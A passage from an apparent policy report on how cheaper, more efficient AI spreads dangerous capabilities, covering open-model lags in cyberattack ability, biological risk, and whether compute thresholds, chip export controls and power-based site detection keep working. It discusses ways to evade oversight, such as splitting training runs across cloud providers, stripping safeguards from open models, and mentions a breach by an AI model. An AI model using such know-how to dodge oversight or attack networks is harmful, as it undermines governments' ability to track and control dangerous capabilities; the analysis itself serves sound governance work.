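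The wait could also be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models are also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but this helps only if V4-Pro occasionally succeeds rather than always getting stuck at the same step.

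The second half of 2027 seems a better guess than the spring, because open models were so far behind on long attacks. The estimate is based on so few models that it could easily be wrong by six months.

### Energy, memory, chips and skill

An attacker who wanted to run such a model privately would need a lot of memory. AsiaOne describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 1.5 terabytes. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold them. Renting the servers would cost about $48 an hour, including roughly $6 for electricity.

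A criminal group could afford this for a few days, but few people could do it at home. Consumer machines whose processor and graphics circuits share memory now offer 128 to 512 gigabytes, up from 10 to 20 in 2020. *Intelligence per Watt* found that the memory of consumer AI hardware grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, or about 45% a year. At that rate, the largest of these machines would take about three years to reach 1.5 terabytes. Distillation could make home use possible sooner by fitting the same skill into a smaller model, while the current shortage of memory chips could delay it.

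Memory limits AI more than energy does, even on a phone, where energy should matter most. An iPhone 16 Pro ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at under 10 watts and used about a tenth of a watt-hour per question. But only small models fit in the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory, and this one took 37 seconds per question and got only 38% right.

Training needs far more energy, but mostly for the first developer to reach a given capability. If the energy needed for a fixed result keeps falling 3.8-fold a year, the 96 GWh training run described earlier would take about 1.2 GWh after 3.3 years. That is about half a megawatt for three months, which an ordinary industrial site could supply. A power shortage might therefore delay new frontier capabilities, and so their later spread, but it would hardly slow other developers in catching up.

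For companies and states that want to train their own models, chips are a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI notes that American export controls and weak domestic production limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, though some smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. For small groups, the harder problem has been skill. A model that can break into a network on its own supplies part of that skill, but the group still has to choose a target, turn access into money or damage, and avoid getting caught.

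### Fixed thresholds and moving targets

Diffusion is most dangerous when an attacker only has to reach a fixed level of ability. If a group can make a weapon that nobody can stop, someone else's better model makes no difference. Every fall in cost increases the number of groups that could make such a weapon. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one group does so that year is 1% with 100 groups and 63% with 10,000.

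Other harms depend on the attacker being ahead of the defender. If a software company has already used a better model to find and fix a flaw, an attacker whose weaker model finds the same flaw six months later gains nothing. Attackers who stay the same distance behind might then be no more dangerous in five years than they are now, even though their models will be far more capable.

Cyberattack belongs mostly in this second group, but only where defenders keep improving. Many hospitals, factories and town councils run old software that they rarely update. Their defences don't improve as attackers' models do, so for them the threshold is fixed. The $168 test is more informative about well-run networks, and weaker ones probably already cost less to break into.

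A performance ceiling in cyber would help defenders if they had fixed almost every flaw that any model could find, because later models would give attackers little new to exploit. But a ceiling would also remove the leader's performance advantage, as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out, so the outcome would depend more on whether cyber itself favours attack. The leader could still run more copies of its model than an attacker could.

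### Biological weapons

Biology is closer to a fixed threshold. If someone released a new pathogen, a better AI model might help design a treatment, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly argue that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

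Rising efficiency does little to widen access to the specialised tools. The first AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At the utilization that Patel and Nishball measured for language models, a single H100 could do that much computation in a little over two days, costing about $100 in rent and using about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Any university department could have paid for it years ago. Making it ten times cheaper would let very few more people afford it, so most of the protection against misuse has to come from something other than the cost of training.

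That protection is largely physical. A design is harmless until someone gets the materials, makes the biological agent, keeps it viable and releases it. These steps take a laboratory, practical skill and time. A biological experiment can last for weeks, whereas an AI agent attacking a network gets feedback on each step within seconds.

General-purpose models could weaken the protection that comes from the need for experience by advising people who lack training, so falling costs might matter here. People disagree about how far advice can replace experience. The spread of capable open models would be a serious danger in its own right if a good adviser could help a beginner through most of the practical difficulties. But if failures come mainly from clumsy technique and missing equipment, controls on materials and laboratories would matter more than controls on models.

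The measured lags don't answer this question. AISI compared open and closed models only on cyber skills and says its results don't carry over to other abilities. The four-month lag in general ability is a rough substitute. It suggests that an open model would soon answer biology questions much as a closed model does, but not that its user could act on the answers.

### Whether a head start is enough for defenders

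Defenders can use the best closed models before comparable open ones exist. A software company could use a frontier model to find and fix flaws in its code, then send out updates before attackers get a model as good. Defenders often also have more money for computing, so they can search more code at once. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to use it to improve their basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences.

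Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by an OpenAI model in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can be used to fend off millions more. The case shows that wider access has some defensive value, which restricting open models would reduce. It doesn't show that giving defenders a head start works, because GLM-5.2 was also available to attackers.

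Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and says companies shouldn't publish models with dangerous capabilities. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Defenders also have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. And if AI companies offer their strongest cyber models only to selected customers, many of the organisations most at risk will get no head start.

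Both sides are right about different defenders. A large cloud company can find a flaw and update its servers within days, so a lead of four to seven months over open models is valuable to it. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment would still be exposed for well over a year after an open model caught up. Its suppliers could protect it better by using the best models to repair the software it already has.

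In biology, a head start of a few months is worth much less. It might be enough time to add a safeguard to a model or tighten checks on people who order materials, but not to develop a vaccine, build the factories to make it and stockpile doses against a threat that nobody has yet identified. Those defences take years and have to be in place before the models that make them necessary arrive.

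## Whether oversight based on computing power survives rising efficiency

Governments can probably track frontier AI developers through their chips and electricity use for several more years, because the largest training runs use more of both each year. Stopping smaller developers from repeating what frontier developers have already done will be much harder. If the energy needed for a fixed result keeps falling 3.8-fold a year, a training run that needs 100 megawatts (MW) today will need about 2 MW in three years and 0.13 MW in five.

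### Why chips seemed governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through computing power, or "compute". Developers also need data and algorithms, but these cost almost nothing to copy, as do finished models. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects.

Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of computing power. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep someone from getting them. Compute is quantifiable, since people can measure it, report it and check the reports. Finally, a few firms dominate key steps in chip production, including designing chips, fabricating them and building the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

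Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, to influence what gets built, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these uses were desirable. They also listed algorithmic and hardware progress among the reasons the approach might fail.

Rising efficiency mainly increases how much a developer can do with a given number of operations, chips or megawatts. It does little to weaken a few firms' control of chipmaking, and it doesn't make operations harder to count. The consequences differ for the three main instruments of oversight.

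| Instrument | Effect of better algorithms | Effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal thresholds on training computation | Equally capable models fall below the threshold | The count stays the same, but more developers can afford to exceed the threshold |
| Controls on chips | Every chip outside the controls achieves more | Countries without the new chips fall further behind |
| Detection of large sites | The same result needs a smaller site | The same result needs a smaller site |

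### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model's safety, among other duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

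California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes its main requirements as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A federal order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP lasted from October 2023 to January 2025.

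Better algorithms let capable models fall below a fixed computing threshold. If the computation needed for the same result falls 2.7-fold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 about 2.3 years from now. Their confidence interval gives a range of 1.3 to 3.9 years. DeepSeek's R1 is already an example, since its training took less than half the computation specified in the EU threshold.

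More efficient chips don't change the number of operations a training run takes, but they do make each operation cheaper. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, which many companies can afford. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

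Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but both changes make sense because they serve different purposes.

To keep covering every model at least as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, regulators would have to lower the threshold about 20-fold, to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years of algorithmic progress. To cover only the frontier, they would have to raise it to between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, because the largest training runs have grown so much. One threshold cannot achieve both goals, and at recent rates the ratio between the two thresholds needed grows about 12-fold every year.

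### Controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in foreign data centers, and a new federal rule aims to close that gap (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). The rule also restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five additional countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

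That deadline comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the semiconductor research firm. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the efficiency that Patel and Nishball calculated for H100 systems, that much power would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than three days if all the chips worked together, though many companies probably share them. A year of algorithmic progress at 2.7-fold would let the same chips produce the same result in about one day.

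Better chips put a country under export controls at a greater disadvantage, as long as the controls keep those chips out. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, in line with the trend, a country limited to chips four years behind the leaders needs nearly four times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. It also needs more chips, which usually cost more than the electricity.

The controls are also expensive for the countries that impose them. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule. It also thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them overseas.

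### Finding sites by their power use

A large training site needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so it also needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centers are too large to hide from grid monitoring and satellite imagery.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest training runs well above 100 MW, and equate 100 MW with the electricity use of about 80,000 households. The power needed to repeat such a run in the same length of time falls as both algorithms and chips improve:

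power needed later = power needed today ÷ (yearly fall in energy)^years

The table starts from 100 MW and uses the central estimate of 3.8-fold and both ends of its range from the section on training energy.

| Yearly fall in energy | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.4 MW | 1.0 MW |
| 3.8-fold | 1.8 MW | 0.13 MW |
| 8.9-fold | 0.14 MW | 0.002 MW |

At the central rate, the site would use as much electricity as about 1,500 homes after three years and 100 homes after five. An inspector would have trouble telling the site from an ordinary business by its power use alone.

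These figures extrapolate uncertain rates. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency came partly from methods that work best in very large training runs, so progress at a few megawatts could be slower. Chip improvement may also slow from 40% a year. The bottom row's five-year figure is the hardest to believe, because it implies that one household's electricity supply could train a model that now needs a large industrial site. Even the top row reduces the power needed to 1 MW.

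Some proposals would require governments to find clusters much smaller than satellites can detect. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, 16 H100s draw about 27 kilowatts, as much as about 20 homes. Officials would have to track the chips from the factory onward, because heat and electricity use would reveal very little.

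### Capability added after training

A developer can make a model more capable without more training by letting it reason for longer, attempt a problem many times or use tools. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the main European, American and British thresholds and found that none covers computation at inference. As an illustration, Ansari describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it uses extra computation for each answer.

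Serving hundreds of millions of people this way would still take enormous data centers, but a small group with a harmful purpose wouldn't need them. The IEA estimates that an agent request with reasoning uses 50 Wh, so a million requests a day would draw only about 2 MW.

Ansari examined twenty ways to govern inference, including ways to verify which model a company is running and to monitor a model's written reasoning. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari rated none adequate against a state that runs its own models, and anyone who retrains an open model can remove the safeguards inside it. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, though a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

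Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This is easier for training, where a customer books thousands of chips for months, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Checking those requests would intrude much more on privacy, since they contain what users write.

### Training at many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their computers without a central coordinator.

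Large companies have a strong reason to spread training across several sites, because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Communication between the sites makes this difficult. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates several times a second. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for much longer before the sites combine their results, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. OpenAI and Google have already trained single models across several data centers.

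Splitting a frontier training run across many sites does little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run split among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would draw more than 800 MW on average. Regulators could easily see the buildings, but they would need other information to know that the sites were training the same model.

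Decentralised training could be harder to oversee, but so far it is small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models. Their computation had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

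Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training runs are unlikely to match the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on home computers. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's computing infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, but its owners built it because it earns them money.

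Volunteer networks don't need to match the frontier to weaken rules that depend on finding large sites. Three years of algorithmic progress at 2.7-fold a year would make 2 × 10^25 FLOP equivalent to about 4 × 10^26 at today's efficiency. Epoch AI's figures suggest that splitting the work among 10,000 computers would reduce its effectiveness about sixfold. That leaves the equivalent of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or two thirds of a recent frontier run. The estimate is optimistic, since Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI training. But it suggests that a very large volunteer network could come close to today's frontier by the end of 2029.

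It might be impossible to shut such a network down. Kryś and colleagues also worry that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a reportable amount of computation. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their customers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could govern it without total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic because the new training methods change where chips can be but don't reduce the number a developer needs. Controls on chip sales would therefore still limit a developer even if its data centers were impossible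 to find.

### Home computers and unfamiliar chips

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. That exemption matters more every year as efficiency rises. Some capable open-weight models already run on a single Apple computer, and rules about large sites don't affect what the computer's owner does with those models.

Home computers are much less useful for training. Even after five years of progress at the central rate, repeating a 100 MW run would take the electricity of 100 homes. Researchers have tried to make ordinary processors competitive with AI chips, and in 2019 one team trained one kind of neural network 3.5 times faster on them than on an Nvidia V100. The method relied on most of the network being inactive for each input, and few developers adopted it.

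The EU threshold counts floating-point operations, so it is unclear how it applies to neuromorphic and analog chips. These chips can multiply two numbers by passing a current through a memory cell, without performing a floating-point operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that laws refer to "operations" instead, which would cover more kinds of hardware.

Regulators would still have to decide what counts as an operation. For the IBM–Micron chip described earlier, they could count the digital arithmetic that each array replaces, which is about 262,000 multiplications and additions per pass. A neuromorphic chip skips inactive neurons and zero weights, so its count would depend on whether regulators include the operations it skips. The count for Microsoft's optical computer would depend on how many passes the signal needs to settle.

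The gap matters little for training thresholds at present, since most of these devices can't train large models. It matters more for chip controls, which could miss a powerful chip if they define performance in digital terms. If someone built a training system 100 times as efficient as a GPU, the power needed to do the work of a 100 MW site would fall to 1 MW in a single step.

### How much time oversight buys

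Defenders of compute-based oversight reply that dangerous capabilities should appear first in frontier models, whose training sites are getting larger. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, which is 40 to 160 times the power in the worked example. Heim and Pilz argue that regulating the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

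How long oversight based on computing power keeps working depends on the smallest site that inspectors can find. At the central rate of efficiency improvement, a capability that first takes 100 MW to train will take 10 MW after 1.7 years and 1 MW after about three and a half. If it first takes 1 GW, it will reach each of those levels 1.7 years later. Inspectors who could reliably find 10 MW sites would therefore have roughly two to three and a half years before others could repeat the training run unnoticed.

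Others can get the capability much sooner if a developer publishes the model's weights. The best open models lag by only four to seven months, far less than any of these periods. A government that monitors only power use would detect the original training run but have no control over the copies. Oversight of large developers gives governments more time if it also covers what developers do with the finished model. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, report worrying results, protect the weights from theft and base release decisions on the test results.

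They also want governments to prepare stricter controls on compute in case AI produces a capability that is inherently hard to defend against. Delay might then be worth its drawbacks even if defenders couldn't catch up. Where defenders can use the time, a delay of a year or two could prevent a lot of harm.

### Repairing the thresholds

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews in a study for the Commission, part of *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, would also let regulators revise thresholds quickly as algorithms improve. But frequent changes make the law less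 predictable, and a company starting a training run might not know which rules will apply when the run ends.

Lowering a computing threshold to keep up with more efficient algorithms soon makes it unworkable. If the computing needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP after five years to cover the same capability. That much computing costs about $70,000 at today's prices, so the rule would apply to university departments and small startups.

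*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a specific threshold. Those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a gap equivalent to about seven years of algorithmic progress.

Laws can instead apply to developers above a certain size. New York's revenue test would still cover a large company that trained an efficient small model, and it wouldn't need to change as algorithms improve. But it would miss a new company that built a dangerous model before it had many customers. Since falling costs make such companies more likely, a revenue test can't be the only test.

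A third approach is to regulate models by what they can do. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported a rebuttal mechanism, which would let a developer show that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes counting a model's users as well. That helps with harms that come from wide use, such as bias, but not with a dangerous model that only a few people have.

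Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but developers can run them fully only once a model exists. A computation threshold can apply before training starts. Ansari therefore treats thresholds as a useful first filter, followed by further checks on the models they catch. That combination seems most sensible, provided regulators can also test models below the threshold.

### The case against thresholds

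Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that thresholds on training computation are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, her main objection is that the relationship between computation and risk isn't stable, and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. How people use a model can matter as much as how its developer trained it.

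Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that data quality, model design and later optimisation all affect capability. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but some evidence supports its point. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The first AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Even the former federal order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 FLOP, was about a thousand times what AlphaFold used.

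CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds that the AI Act began as a technology-neutral law about how people use AI systems, and that a single threshold for training computation departs from that principle. Lawmakers tied the rule to one way of building AI, so the spread of reasoning models and unconventional chips makes this a practical problem.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls computation an imperfect proxy for risk and says that some models trained with little computation could be dangerous. It argues that computation also tracks cost, so a threshold limits the burden to developers who can afford it. A regulator can also check a FLOP count more easily than a claim about how dangerous a model is.

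Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when a developer crosses the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written by a longtime sceptic, accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few leading companies to talk to the government, but objects to using them to impose costs on developers. A mistake wastes some paperwork if developers only have to file a report, but if they face a ban, it could stop useful work while a more dangerous model that uses fewer operations goes ahead. Rising efficiency makes such mistakes more common, so it weakens the case for bans based on computation alone much more than the case for reporting.

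### Restricting efficiency research

A ban on large training runs would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to get the same result from smaller ones. Scher and colleagues' proposal would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. It would also restrict certain AI research so that better algorithms don't make the limits useless.

Limits on compute alone might slow algorithmic research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computation it took to develop each of the inventions it examined in leading open models. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. A limit on compute alone would therefore probably leave much algorithmic progress unaffected, which is why people who want a lasting halt also want to restrict the research.

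Such restrictions would have significant drawbacks. If algorithms had stopped improving three years ago, an answer of a given quality would take roughly 40 times as much energy as it does now, assuming the 3.5-fold annual gain estimated earlier from the prices of open models. Electricity demand would be higher, or fewer people could use AI. Safety researchers and defenders would also pay more for their experiments.

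Restrictions on research into more efficient algorithms would be harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. An idea for a better algorithm can start on a whiteboard, and the same mathematics may have uses outside AI. Inspectors would have to look into universities and private companies and decide which projects were too dangerous to continue. AI systems now find efficiency gains too, so the rules would also have to cover what people ask their models to work on. A country that ignored the restrictions could gain an advantage that satellites would not detect.

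People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe by default may accept the drawbacks of restricting efficiency research, because they think a halt of only a few years is too short. Governments that mainly want to know what frontier developers are building don't need such restrictions, because those developers keep using efficiency gains for larger training runs.
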